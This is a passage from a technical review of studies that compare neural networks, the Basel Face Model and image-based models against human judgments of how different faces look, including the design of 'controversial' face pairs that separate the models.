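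BFM distance predicted which side of the line a pair fell on slightly better than the angle or the difference in length did. The pairs varied widely in how different their faces were, which may have encouraged people to place the line generously, since a moderate difference looks small next to a very large one.

### The 16 models

| Type | Models | What the distance compares |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | VGG-Face, VGG-Object, VGG–BFM-identity, VGG–BFM-latents, AlexNet, HMAX | Activation values at the best layer |
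| Basel Face Model | Distance, angle | The 398 coordinates that generated each face |
| 2D face model | Active appearance model | Shape and appearance estimated from the image |
| Image descriptors | Pixels, GIST, Eigenfaces | Colour values, local contrast, or position in a space built from 5,000 photographs |
| 3D geometry | Mesh, three configural models | The whole surface, or the positions of 30 key points, the distances between them, or the ratios of those distances |

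The four VGG networks share the VGG-16 architecture but differ in training. VGG-Face learned to identify people in photographs, and VGG-Object learned to classify objects. VGG–BFM-identity learned to identify artificial people generated with the BFM. VGG–BFM-latents learned inverse rendering on BFM images. AlexNet is an older object classifier, and HMAX is a four-layer network inspired by the visual cortex.

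An active appearance model finds landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, and describes how the image looks around them. The one in this comparison was built from 3,283 photographs on which people had marked 68 landmarks. It reduces a face to 20 numbers for shape and 150 for appearance.

GIST is much simpler and requires no training on faces. It uses Gabor filters, each of which responds to changes between light and dark at one scale and orientation. *Skeletal descriptions of shape provide unique perceptual information for object recognition* describes applying filters at four scales and eight orientations, dividing the image into 16 regions, and averaging each filter's responses within each region. With 32 filters and 16 regions, this gives 512 numbers. Averaging makes GIST less sensitive than raw pixels to small shifts. If an eyebrow sits slightly higher in one face, many pixels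 change, but the average response in that region may hardly change.

The BFM and the 3D geometry models have an advantage over any program that works from an image, because they use the data used to generate the images. The researchers computed the other models' distances from the same frontal images that people saw.

### The ranking

Every model correlated significantly with the judgments. Jozwik and colleagues plot these correlations as bars and test the differences between them.

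On set A, VGG-Face scored highest, and the active appearance model did not differ significantly from it. Only these two models significantly outperformed plain BFM distance. On set B, VGG-Face again scored highest, but not significantly higher than the active appearance model, GIST, AlexNet, VGG-Object or VGG–BFM-identity. Only VGG-Face and VGG–BFM-latents outperformed BFM distance on this set. The judgments of set B were noisier, which made real differences between models harder to detect.

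Fitting a sigmoid to each model's distances raised every score, especially the low ones, without changing the ranking much. VGG-Face was still first and was now the only model to outperform BFM distance on either set. The researchers name no single winner across both sets. Their leading group includes BFM distance, the active appearance model, GIST and deep networks with different training.

Training on BFM faces gave no advantage over training on photographs, even though the test faces also came from the BFM. On set A, neither BFM-trained network beat VGG-Face or explained anything that the other models did not. A network trained on photographs of real people evidently transfers well to computer-generated faces, at least those facing the camera.

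The angle between two faces was a poor predictor because it ignores how far each face is from the average. If two faces lie in the same direction from the average, one 5.7 units away and the other 40, the angle between them is zero even though they are 34 units apart.

The configural models also fell well behind the leading models, even though they used exact measurements from the 3D surface. They are based on the idea, long argued by psychologists, that people recognize faces by the spacing of their features, such as the distance between the eyes relative to the length of the nose. The active appearance model, which combines landmark positions with the look of the skin and features around them, did far better.

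### What the ranking suggests about face statistics

Jozwik and colleagues conclude that human face perception is tuned to the statistics of real faces. BFM distance predicted people's judgments better than the 3D mesh did, which supports this conclusion. In the mesh, a direction of variation counts for more if it moves the surface further. In the BFM, one standard deviation counts the same along every axis, so a small physical change can matter as much as a large one if it is equally unusual. BFM distance should therefore predict the judgments better if people judge a difference by how unusual it is.

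But the leading group included GIST, which contains no statistics of faces, and VGG-Object, which was trained to classify objects. Information about how faces vary may help a model match these judgments, but the experiment doesn't show that it is necessary.

Some of the follow-up results depend heavily on how the researchers sampled the faces. BFM distance based on shape alone predicted the judgments about as well as the full distance, and so did distance based on texture alone. Because the directions were random in a space with 199 axes for shape and 199 for texture, shape contributes about half of the squared distance in every pair, with a standard deviation of only 3.5 percentage points. The shape and texture distances are therefore each always close to 0.71 times the full distance. Someone who looked only at skin colouring could have arranged the pairs in nearly the same order as someone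 who looked only at head shape, so we can't tell from these data whether people use shape or texture.

A similar problem affects the result about the number of axes. The match improved quickly as the researchers included the first ten components of shape and of texture, and with 50 it was close to that of the full model. They infer that a much smaller space may be enough to explain the judgments. However, under random sampling, the distance along 20 of the 398 axes usually stays within about 15 percent of its expected share of the full distance, so some of the early improvement would have occurred whichever axes people cared about. The researchers add that the later components may be hard to see at the resolution of the images.

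They also tested a model with only four axes, for height, weight, age and gender, and it did substantially worse than the best models. An earlier study had found that combinations of features resembling age and weight predicted dissimilarity best. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that their pairs didn't vary enough in these respects. This is plausible given the sampling, since four axes out of 398 account on average for about 1 percent of the squared distance.

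### Many models, one set of predictions

The models' predictions for the 232 pairs had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another, with a range of 0.41 to 0.99. Two models share about 66 percent of their variance at a correlation of 0.81 and 98 percent at 0.99. If two models order the pairs almost identically, human judgments can hardly show which model predicts them better, however precise the data are.

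To find out what each model added, the researchers predicted the judgments from a weighted sum of all the models' distances, then removed one model at a time and measured how much less variance the rest explained. This drop is the removed model's unique variance. It was significant but very small on both sets for VGG-Face, the active appearance model and the BFM angle. The angle predicts badly by itself, but it may carry information about a pair's position relative to the average face that the other models lack.

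A model can be right about how people judge faces and still have a small unique variance. If two models make identical predictions, removing either one leaves the explained variance unchanged, so both have a unique variance of zero, even if one of them describes exactly how people judge faces. The analysis does show that the other models could account for most of the variance that VGG-Face explained. Consistent with this, the weighted combination of all the models did not outperform the best single one.

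### The layers

In all four VGG networks, the match with human judgments peaked in the late convolutional layers and declined in the fully connected layers that follow. So in VGG-Face, the embedding that best matched human judgments came from an earlier layer than the one closest to the identity output.

The peak was in the same part of the network after four kinds of training, so the training objective can't be its only cause, and the architecture may contribute. Late convolutional layers respond to fairly complex patterns but still preserve a rough map of where each pattern occurs in the image, whereas the fully connected layers mix all the positions. That map could help in judging differences in shape when the faces are all frontal and aligned. If this explanation is right, the best layer should be different for faces in varying poses. Guo and colleagues found the peak in the middle convolutional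 layers for frontal Basel faces and in a different layer when the poses varied.

Choosing the best layer probably gave the networks a small advantage that BFM distance and the active appearance model did not get. Jozwik and colleagues cross-validated the sigmoid curves and the weights of the combined model over both people and face pairs. They don't appear to have cross-validated the choice of layer, since each network is represented by its highest-performing layer. A correlation of about 0.8 over 232 pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Choosing the best of 16 equally good layers therefore adds about 0.01 to the score if the layers' errors correlate at 0.9, and about 0.04 if the errors are independent.

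### An earlier tie between a face space and simple filters

Five years earlier, Carlin and Kriegeskorte had compared models of face perception and met the same difficulty. They used a face space based on 200 people. Because randomly drawn faces differ so little in their distances, they took a flat slice through the space and placed 12 faces on it, in four directions from the average face and at 30, 100 and 170 percent of the typical distance. Each of the ten participants saw faces from a different slice, so the results don't depend on a single set of faces.

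People saw the faces as slowly turning heads. On each trial, they chose which of two pairs of faces differed more, and a pair's perceived dissimilarity was the percentage of trials on which they chose it. Perceived dissimilarity had an average correlation of 0.83 with distance in the face space.

The researchers then fitted several models of how neurons might encode the faces:

- In the ramp model, each simulated neuron responds more strongly the further a face lies in its preferred direction.
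- In the exemplar model, each neuron responds most strongly to one location in the face space.
- The Gabor model has no face space. It applies filters at five spatial scales to the image.

All of them explained almost all the explainable variance in the judgments, and the differences between them were negligible. The behavioural data therefore could not show whether a theory about faces explains the judgments better than a bank of filters for edges and contrast.

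Brain scans of the same people only partly distinguished the models. In the fusiform face area, a region that responds more strongly to faces than to objects, the ramp and Gabor models predicted the distances between activity patterns similarly well, and both reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling. The exemplar model did about as well, but it also predicted that overall activity would fall for more distinctive faces, and the measured activity rose. A model can therefore predict the distances correctly and still be wrong about how the brain produces them.

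Carlin and Kriegeskorte attribute the tie to the way faces vary. Thicker eyebrows or lips move a face to a different point in the face space and also change the contrast at particular orientations in the image. The researchers had removed simple image cues by cropping the faces to a soft-edged oval and equalizing their brightness distributions, but distances in the face space predicted pixel differences better in the adjusted images than in the originals.

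The results for rotated heads were also inconclusive. In the brain scans, the Gabor model's responses to a left view and its mirror-image right view were similar once the researchers accounted for the scanner averaging over many neurons. The two views activate mirrored sets of filters, so their average activity is similar. This explanation applies only to mirrored views in brain scans, but it shows that a representation can look insensitive to viewpoint without any mechanism for recognizing a head from different angles.

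### One view, one light and one face space

GIST's good performance in the later study fits earlier results. Jozwik and colleagues note that Gabor-based models had done well before on tightly controlled images, and they doubt that GIST would do as well with natural changes in pose and lighting.

All the faces looked straight ahead under the same light, so nearly every difference between two pictures was a difference between the faces. A network therefore gains nothing here from being able to tell a broad jaw from a turned head, or a dark complexion from a shadow, though this ability is a large part of face recognition. The experiment can't show whether a network that agrees with people on these pairs would still agree with them when the camera moves, or whether it would make the same mistakes they do.

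The researchers acknowledge that the fixed view makes it harder to reject image-based models, but argue that it gave those models their best chance. BFM coordinates don't change with pose or lighting, so varying either would have given BFM distance a trivial advantage over every image-based model. This is a good reason to fix the view when the main question is whether a statistical face space can compete with image-based models. But it doesn't support the further inference that the winning networks represent faces as people do, because models can pass an easy test for different reasons.

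Failures on an easy test are more informative. Even with exact measurements of aligned faces, the configural models predicted the judgments poorly. Changes in pose or lighting would make the task harder for people, but would not obviously support the idea that people compare faces mainly by the spacing of their features.

The faces were also generated by one of the models being tested, the BFM. Sampling evenly by length and angle guarantees large differences in BFM distance, so the experiment was well suited to revealing the BFM's strengths and weaknesses. It could miss the strengths and weaknesses of models that respond to things the BFM doesn't vary, such as hair. Jozwik and colleagues say it is unclear whether this helped or hurt the BFM relative to the other models, or what an unbiased set of faces would look like. They point out that the active appearance model and the deep networks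 did very well even though they had learned from other faces.

The evidence somewhat favours VGG-Face. It came first on two sets of faces and explained a little that no other model did. But an object classifier and a set of contrast filters did not differ significantly from it on the second set, so its success isn't strong evidence that people's face perception works like face identification. The researchers suggested choosing future faces so that the leading models make different predictions. Guo and colleagues later did this with controversial pairs, after finding no significant differences between six networks on random frontal Basel faces.

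## Faces in video clips: intermediate layers against final layers

The Basel faces all looked straight ahead under the same light. *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used 707 video clips of unfamiliar people. (This Guo is not the lead author of the 2026 experiments by Guo, Schütt and colleagues.) In networks trained to identify people, intermediate layers matched human judgments much better than the final layer did.

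### The clips and the arrangement task

The clips come from YouTube and mostly show people talking in interviews. Each lasts four seconds and has no sound. The people vary in age, gender, ethnicity, expression and the direction they face. The researchers divided the clips into 11 sets of 59 and one set of 58.

Thirty-nine online workers judged how similar the faces looked. Each worker saw a set of faces as thumbnails around a circle and dragged them inside, placing similar faces close together. Hovering over a thumbnail played its clip. The researchers asked each worker to arrange three sets, and at least ten workers arranged each set. The researchers used the distance between two thumbnails, averaged over workers, as the measure of how different the two faces looked.

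This is a fast way to collect judgments, since one arrangement of 59 faces gives 1,711 distances. The 12 sets cover 20,474 pairs, about 8 percent of all possible pairs of the 707 clips. But at most three faces can all be equally far from one another on a flat surface, so a worker can't show that four people look equally different. A worker with 59 faces to place may also be tempted to sort them by one or two obvious differences. Guo, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that showing so many faces at once makes it hard to use subtler information.

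Their noise ceiling is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reproducible an average over several people is. If any two of k people correlate at r̄, then

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Alpha was 0.74, which with ten people per set implies a correlation of only about 0.22 between two individuals. Individuals therefore agreed weakly, but the group average was fairly stable. A perfect model could reach a correlation of √0.74, or about 0.86, with that average, because its predictions have no noise. Alpha is lower because it estimates the correlation with the average of another ten people, which is also noisy.

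### Five networks and one distance for each pair of clips

| Network | Trained on | Accuracy at matching faces | Layer closest to the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Faces | 99.77% | Residual unit 46 of 49 |
| AlexNet | Faces | 98.75% | Last pooling layer |
| VGG-16 | Faces | 98.45% | Convolutional layer 12 of 13 |
| AlexNet | Objects | 68.43% | A fully connected layer (fc2) |
| VGG-16 | Objects | 68.30% | A fully connected layer (fc2) |

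ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, consists mainly of residual units, which are small groups of layers that add their output to their input instead of replacing it. All three face-trained networks learned from 5.8 million images of 85,742 celebrities, and the other two learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Guo, Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on 6,000 pairs of photographs. The task was to decide whether both showed the same person, and guessing would score 50 percent.

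These networks take still images, so the researchers processed each clip as 120 separate frames. In every frame, software found the face and five landmarks on it, then aligned and cropped the image. The researchers averaged the 120 frame embeddings at a given layer. The distance between two clips was 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their averages. Reordering the frames would not change the average, so these distances reflect which views and expressions a clip contains but not how the face moves from one to the next.

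### How the match changed across the layers

In all three face-trained networks, the correlation with the judgments peaked in the late-intermediate layers and was much lower in the final layers. Guo, Ma and colleagues plot the correlation for every layer and describe the highest correlations as close to the noise ceiling of 0.74.

The best layers of all five networks together explained only 27.5 percent of the variance in the judgments, a correlation of about 0.52. An alpha of 0.74 means that roughly 74 percent of the variance is reproducible, so these layers explained a little over a third of what a model could explain. The final layers together explained 5.4 percent, a correlation of about 0.23.

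Face-trained networks clearly beat object-trained networks at the best layers, accounting for 27.2 of the 27.5 percentage points. The object-trained networks correlated weakly with the judgments at every layer, but at the final layers they accounted for 4.1 of the 5.4 points.

Face training gave a much smaller advantage on the Basel faces, where an object classifier came close to VGG-Face. One likely reason is that those faces varied little in gender and age, and these differences dominated the judgments of the clips. The advantage can't be attributed to the identification task alone, because the face-trained networks were also trained on millions of aligned, cropped faces like the ones in the test, while the object-trained networks were trained on ordinary photographs.

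With the Basel faces, VGG-16's correlations peaked at a late convolutional layer whatever its training. With the clips, they again peaked at a late convolutional layer after face training, but at a fully connected layer after object training. Fully connected layers therefore don't always fit worse, and the decline in the face-trained networks may have more to do with what they learned than with the type of layer. This is only modest evidence, because a peak means little when the correlations are low at every layer.

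### Why identity training might spoil the match

All three face-trained networks learned with the ArcFace loss, a formula that scores how badly the network is doing and that training tries to minimize. Every person in the training set has a direction in the space of the final embedding. For an image of person y, the loss is

L = −ln [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / (e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j)) ]

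Here θ_y is the angle between the image's embedding and that person's direction, and the sum runs over the angles θ_j to everyone else's directions. The constant s sets the scale. The margin m makes the task harder by requiring the embedding to be closer to the right person's direction than to anyone else's by a clear amount.

The loss falls when an image moves towards its own person's direction, whatever the pose and lighting, and away from everyone else's. The largest terms in the sum come from the people the image is most easily confused with, so training pushes lookalikes apart hardest. For example, it would strongly separate two similar young women, whom people sorting faces by appearance would put close together.

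To test whether this could account for the mismatch, Guo, Ma and colleagues had another 121 workers label each clip for gender, age, ethnicity, expression and head direction. For each label, the researchers compared the average distance between faces in different groups with the average distance within a group. In the human arrangements, gender made the largest difference, followed by age and ethnicity. Expression made little difference and head direction made none. In the face-trained networks, gender, age and ethnicity affected the distances most in the late-intermediate layers and much less in the last few. In the object-trained networks, these three labels had only a weak effect.

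These results support the idea that the final layer fits worse because it no longer groups people by what they share. They count against loss of pose information as the cause, since neither the last layers nor people's judgments depended on head direction, which should have improved the match.

The researchers also conclude that the final layers carry little information about these categories, but distances can't establish that. Suppose gender were one of 512 independent axes in the final embedding, all with the same variance. It would contribute only about 0.2 percent of the average squared distance between two faces, but that axis alone would be enough to recover each person's gender. The final layer may therefore still contain the information even if it barely affects the distances.

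### Comparing people within one category

If shared categories explain the mismatch, the final layer might do better when people judge differences between individuals. Guo, Ma and colleagues raised this possibility in an April 2022 preprint and tested it for the published paper. They selected four groups of 15 to 20 clips, with the people in each group similar in gender, ethnicity, age, expression and head direction. One group showed white women aged 21 to 30 with happy expressions, all facing right. Twenty-five new participants per group rated the similarity of every pair on a scale from 1 to 10.

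The intermediate layers no longer matched these ratings, and the final layer did no better. Guo, Ma and colleagues report that every correlation between the networks' distances and the ratings was below 0.039, against a noise ceiling of 0.86.

The researchers take this as further evidence that gender, age and ethnicity produced most of the match in the arrangement task, and the collapse of the intermediate layers does support that. It doesn't show why the final layer failed. They suggest that people and networks use different information to tell individuals apart, but the experiment leaves other possibilities open:

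- The faces within a group differed less than the faces in a full set, and a narrow range usually lowers correlations. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the average ratings were highly reproducible.
- The clips played on a loop while participants rated them. The researchers wanted the task to bring out movement as well as individual features, and the averaged embeddings leave out most information about movement.

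Several networks did well on the Basel faces, which hardly differed in age or gender, so the result doesn't show that networks can predict only coarse categories. However, the Basel pairs ranged from identical faces to extreme opposites.

The causal part of the explanation is still a conjecture. Testing it would require networks trained on the same face images with different objectives, but the face-trained networks here all had the same objective. The researchers also suggest that the final layers may be biased towards the celebrity photographs they learned from. The final layers of the three face-trained networks correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.66, so their distances follow a common pattern that people's judgments don't. That pattern could come from the identification task or from the photographs, since the networks shared both.

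Comparing the networks across types of training doesn't settle this either, because the face-trained and object-trained networks differed in both task and images. In *Not so fast*, the first version of the paper from 2021, Guo, Ma and colleagues found that the two types had similar distances in their early and middle layers. At the final layer, the correlation between their distances was below 0.08, so training evidently changes the end of a network most.

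### What the brain responses add

Brain scans offer a partial check on whether the final layer did badly only because the workers chose to sort by gender. The 21 people in the scanner watched the clips without comparing faces. In brain regions that respond more to faces than to objects, ArcFace's best intermediate layer correlated with the activity patterns more than five times as strongly as its final layer did.

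The comparison with brain activity is less helpful than it seems, because all the correlations between networks and brain activity were below 0.1, while the noise ceiling in these regions averaged about 0.4. In the face-trained AlexNet, the first convolutional layer matched the brain best, so the match may partly reflect simple image properties such as edges and colours. Face training also gave no advantage here, unlike in the arrangement task. The human judgments also correlated with brain activity at less than 0.1, so we can learn little from the scans about how people made those judgments.

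### What natural clips gain and lose

The faces in the clips vary in pose, which is necessary for testing whether people disregard pose when they judge looks. The clips also include differences in age, ethnicity and expression, which people notice in everyday life and which the Basel pairs largely lacked.

The drawback of video clips is that the researchers cannot control which features vary together. Men and women in interviews tend to differ in hair, make-up and clothing as well as in the face itself. The workers could see the whole clip, while the networks received only a crop around the face. Unlike the BFM, the clips provide no known distance between two people to compare with the judgments, and no way to change the shape of a face while keeping its colouring.

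The mix of people in a set can also greatly affect the score. In a set of 30 women and 29 men, 870 of the 1,711 pairs, or 51 percent, consist of a man and a woman. If workers placed these pairs one standard deviation further apart than same-gender pairs, using the standard deviation of distances within each type of pair, a model that encoded only gender would correlate with their judgments at about 0.45. In a set of only women, the same model would predict no differences. A model built from the raters' labels for gender, age and ethnicity would therefore be a useful baseline, because it would show how much the networks predict beyond those labels.

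The clips also don't test the final layer on what it does best. Each face has only one clip, so no pair shows the same person twice, and the experiment can't test whether people and networks both place different-looking clips of one person close together.

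## Designing face pairs on which the networks disagree

Different networks often predict similar judgments for randomly chosen faces, and most of the 16 models did so even for the 232 carefully spaced Basel pairs. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) therefore used the networks to design the faces. Their method starts with random faces and changes them until the networks order the pairs differently. Such pairs are called controversial. Guo and colleagues later extended the method to faces in varying poses and to photorealistic faces.

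### Two invented models and six pairs

Suppose one model compares only the 3D shapes of two heads, while another compares only the colours and edges in the two images. Because shape and surface detail tend to vary together, random pairs that differ a lot by one measure usually differ a lot by the other. The ranks below run from 1 for the most similar pair to 6 for the most different. The shape model and the participant give the same ranks for both sets of pairs.

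| Face pair | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Image model, random pairs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Image model, redesigned pairs | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

On the random pairs, the shape model's Spearman correlation with the participant is 0.943 and the image model's is 0.886. If the participant had also swapped B and C, the image model would have had the higher correlation.

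In the redesigned set, pair B shows two nearly identical heads with very different colouring, and pair E shows two quite different heads with almost the same colouring. The shape model still scores 0.943, but the image model now scores −0.6. A mistake by the participant is very unlikely to reverse a gap of that size.

Guo and colleagues suggest another reason why random faces don't reveal differences between networks. Networks are flexible enough to fit many kinds of function, and different networks may make similar predictions for images like those they were trained on.

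Choosing pairs with a wider range of differences did little to distinguish the networks. In Golan and colleagues' systematic set, each screen of six pairs had one identical pair, one pair from opposite corners of the permitted range of Basel coordinates, and four pairs spaced evenly in between. People agreed closely about these pairs, so the noise ceiling was high, but all the networks came close to it, and the differences between them were small and mostly not significant.

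### A network layer in place of the participant

Both papers compare six networks with the VGG-16 architecture. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from Basel faces. Two are autoencoders, one trained on each kind of image. One learned inverse rendering from Basel faces, and one learned to classify objects in photographs.

No human judgments exist when the researchers design the faces, so a layer of one network stands in for the participant. The procedure is:

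1. Generate 144 random faces and group them into 72 pairs, six to a screen.
2. Choose one layer of one network as the stand-in, and treat its distances as if they were a participant's judgments.
3. Score every layer of all six networks against those distances, and keep each network's best score.
4. Take the score of the network that the stand-in belongs to, and subtract the highest score of any other network.
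5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the 96 layers as the stand-in, and combine the results into one number, the utility.
6. Work out how a small change in each face's coordinates would affect the utility, and change the faces slightly in the direction that raises it.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the utility no longer rises or after 1,000 rounds.

Step 6 uses gradient ascent to adjust 57,312 numbers, 398 coordinates for each of 144 Basel faces. Testing each number separately would take far too long, but a single gradient computation gives the effect on the utility of a small change to each one. Computing the gradient requires every operation between the coordinates and the utility to be differentiable, including the graphics program that draws the faces, so Golan and colleagues built a differentiable approximation of the Basel renderer.

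The search finds a local peak, which may not be the best possible set of faces. Guo and colleagues run it from different random starting faces and call the results "optimized" rather than "optimal". They also average the utility over ten slightly shifted versions of the images at each step, because participants don't all look at exactly the same point.

### The utility function

Let ỹ(m, l) be the distances from layer l of network m when it serves as the stand-in, and ŷ(m′, l′) the distances from layer l′ of a candidate network m′. The function ψ gives the average correlation between two lists of distances within the 12 screens. For one stand-in layer, the two scores to compare are

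own = the highest ψ(ỹ(m, l), ŷ(m, l′)) over all layers l′ of the same network

rival = the highest ψ(ỹ(m, l), ŷ(m′, l′)) over all layers l′ of all other networks m′

and the utility of the whole set of faces is

U = Σ p(m) Σ p(l | m) × f(own − rival), with f(x) = −exp(−10x)

The sums run over the networks and their layers. Before the experiment, the researchers have no reason to favour any network or layer, so p(m) is 1/6 and p(l | m) is 1/16. U is then an unweighted average over the 96 combinations of network and layer.

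The function f makes failures count much more than successes. It equals −2.72 when a rival leads by 0.1, −1 when the scores are equal and −0.37 when the right network leads by 0.1. Turning a deficit of 0.1 into a tie raises f by 1.72, while extending a lead from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it by only 0.012.

Without f, the search could raise the average by pushing well-separated networks further apart. Suppose there are two stand-ins. In one set of faces, the right network leads by 0.3 for one stand-in and trails by 0.1 for the other. In another set, it leads by 0.1 for both. The average lead is 0.1 in each set, but the average of f is −1.38 for the first set and −0.37 for the second, so the search picks the second set, which identifies the right network for both stand-ins. When Golan and colleagues replaced f(x) with x, the faces identified the right network less often, and the quality of the sets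 varied more from run to run.

Comparing the right network with its strongest rival serves the same purpose. With an average over rivals, the average could get much worse while one rival remained indistinguishable from the right network, and one such rival is enough to spoil the experiment. Golan and colleagues also tried the average, and it worked less well.

### Why the layer is treated as unknown

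The experiment is meant to compare kinds of training, so it doesn't matter which layer matches people best. The right network gets credit if any of its layers matches the stand-in. The same rule applies to its rivals, which have 80 layers between them. If the researchers had instead treated the 96 layers as 96 separate models, the closest competitor of layer 9 would often have been layer 8 or 10 of the same network, and much of the search would have gone into separating neighbouring layers.

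This also matches the later analysis of the human data, which scores each network by the layer that best predicts the other participants.

With equal weights, an early layer counts as much as a late one, although early layers of different networks make similar predictions and are the hardest to tell apart. Because f gives most weight to the hardest cases, much of the optimization probably goes into separating early layers, even if human judgments resemble later ones.

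### Pearson's correlation during the search

Guo and colleagues score the human data with Spearman's correlation but use Pearson's during the search. Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the six pairs. A slight change to a face usually leaves that order unchanged, so ρ stays the same and gives the search no direction to follow. When two pairs swap places, ρ jumps. Pearson's r, however, responds to every small change in the distances.

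Using Pearson's correlation in place of Spearman's can mislead the search, because the two measures can disagree. If the stand-in's distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a rival's are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50, Pearson's r is 0.71 but Spearman's ρ is 1. The search could count these networks as partly separated although the rank-based analysis can't distinguish them. Guo and colleagues therefore use Spearman's correlation again when they test the finished sets.

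### Three copies of each network

Two networks with the same architecture, task and training images still differ if their training starts from different random weights. The researchers trained three copies of each network from different starting weights. One copy supplied the stand-in layers. Another was the reference, which they scored against the stand-in during the search and later against people. They held back the third to test the finished faces.

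If the same copy were both stand-in and reference, its score would always be a perfect 1. The search would only have to lower the rivals' scores, and it could do so by exploiting quirks of that copy's weights unrelated to its training objective. With separate copies, the search must also find faces on which two networks with the same training agree. Golan and colleagues found that using a single copy only slightly reduced the quality of the faces.

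### Keeping the images face-like

Left to itself, gradient ascent quickly pushes the most important Basel coordinates several standard deviations from the average, and the faces turn into implausible caricatures. Both papers therefore limit each coordinate α by writing it as

α = 2 tanh(α′)

The search can give α′ any value, but each coordinate of α always stays between −2 and 2. This limit is fairly strict for individual coordinates, since a randomly drawn face has about 18 of its 398 coordinates outside that range. It is looser for the face as a whole, because a face with every coordinate close to a limit would lie almost 40 standard deviations from the average face, twice as far as a typical random face.

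StyleGAN3 has no such simple boundary between faces and other images. Guo and colleagues instead run each image through YOLO5Face, a face-detection network, and convert its output into a probability that the image shows a face. They add the average logarithm of this probability to the utility. The logarithm is close to zero for a probability near 1 and falls to −4.6 for a probability of 0.01, which steers the search away from images that stop looking like faces.

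The face-detector penalty guards against gross failures but does not test whether the faces look natural. The researchers calibrated the detector by contrasting faces with scrambled faces, and it sees each image at only 32 × 32 pixels, too coarse to show fine flaws. The penalty is also averaged over 144 images, so a single image with a face probability of 0.01 lowers the total by only about 0.03. Guo and colleagues also excluded sets with visible artefacts or otherwise unnatural faces.

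### Testing the faces by model recovery

Model recovery checks whether an analysis can identify the model that generated simulated data. Here it tests a set of faces before anyone pays participants to judge them. The researchers generate a simulated participant's distances from a layer of one network's held-back third copy, add random noise, and score the reference copies of all six networks against the result. The simulation succeeds if the network that generated the data scores highest, whichever of its layers matched. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time.

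One unit of noise equals the standard deviation of the layer's distances on random faces. Golan and colleagues varied the noise from 0 to 15 units. Guo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of the 96 layers at each noise level. Both papers plot accuracy against noise level. In the 2022 simulations, the controversial set gave higher accuracy than the random and systematic sets, especially when there was noise. In the 2026 simulations, the controversial sets gave higher accuracy than the random ones for frontal Basel faces, Basel faces in varying poses and StyleGAN3 faces.

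The same amount of noise lowers accuracy less when a set's distances are more spread out, so part of the gain could come from larger differences between pairs rather than more disagreement between networks. This spread probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the systematic set was designed to have widely spread distances and still gave lower accuracy.

Golan and colleagues also used model recovery to test which changes to the faces matter. Optimizing only the texture coordinates, which control surface colouring, was almost as effective as optimizing texture and shape together, while optimizing only the shape coordinates was far less effective. The networks' disagreements about these frontal faces therefore seem to depend heavily on colouring, so an experiment with such pairs may reveal more about how a network handles colouring than how it handles shape.

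Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, describe recovery accuracy as a generalization of statistical power to more than two models. In their simulations of judgments about objects, they set the noise to match the disagreement between real participants. Guo and colleagues' curves cover a range of noise levels, none of them matched to human data, so they show which faces are better for the experiment but not how often the experiment would identify the right network with real participants.

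More data can't always make up for a design that fails to separate the models. Avitan and Golan fitted the representations of 20 vision models to simulated judgments, and model recovery accuracy stayed below 80 percent even with millions of trials. The networks in the face experiments are fitted much less flexibly, since only the choice of layer depends on the judgments.

All these simulations assume that one of the six candidate networks is correct. Human judgments don't come from any of them, so even with a set of face pairs that gives perfect recovery in simulation, the network that best matches people could be only the least wrong of the six, or could match them for an unrelated reason.

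### Selecting 12 sets out of 36

Guo and colleagues generated 36 controversial sets for each of the three kinds of faces. They excluded the unnatural-looking ones, then chose 12 based on recovery accuracy. They made this choice without human judgments, so it couldn't favour the network that people turned out to match.

Each of the 12 sets has a random counterpart generated from the same random seed. The search started with the counterpart's faces and changed them, so a difference in results between the two sets reflects the optimization rather than the choice of starting faces.

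### The first results with people

In 2022, Golan and colleagues had 90 people arrange pairs of faces, with 30 people each for the random, systematic and controversial sets. On the random and systematic pairs, no network was significantly better than all the others. On the controversial pairs, the inverse-rendering network was significantly better than the other five. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 new people and a second controversial set, and the same network again performed best.

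Two sets of faces is a small sample, and the significance tests accounted only for variation between people. When Guo and colleagues used 12 sets of controversial frontal Basel faces, the inverse-rendering network still scored highest, but its score no longer differed significantly from those of three of the five other models.

In *Face-Off*, Guo, Golan and colleagues used a variant of the method in a brain-scanning study. They recorded responses in the fusiform face area to 24 controversial faces and to 24 faces chosen to vary as much as possible. Only the controversial faces revealed which network matched the responses best, and it was again the inverse-rendering network. The data are preliminary and come from one participant, so they are better evidence of the faces' usefulness than of how human brains work in general.

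### Are the faces unnatural or unfair?

A network might fail on optimized faces and still be a good account of how people see ordinary ones. The search selects unusual combinations of features, such as very different colouring on nearly identical heads, which people may rarely see. It may also find images unlike any the network was trained on, for which the network's distances mean little.

The random pairs allow a partial check on whether the optimized faces distorted the comparison, since distortion should change which networks do best. Guo and colleagues report that the order of the networks was largely the same on the controversial pairs and that the differences mostly grew. The evidence is clearest for the Basel faces in varying poses, where every network that significantly outperformed another on random pairs also did so on controversial ones. The frontal Basel faces can't provide this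 check because the networks didn't differ significantly on the random pairs.

The StyleGAN3 results include a clear exception. The inverse-rendering network significantly outperformed the network trained to identify Basel faces on random pairs (by 0.10 in z), but did significantly worse than it on controversial pairs (by 0.09). The two leading networks were the same in both conditions, so the exception doesn't affect the main result, but it means a ranking from controversial pairs may not hold for ordinary faces, especially for the lower-ranked networks.

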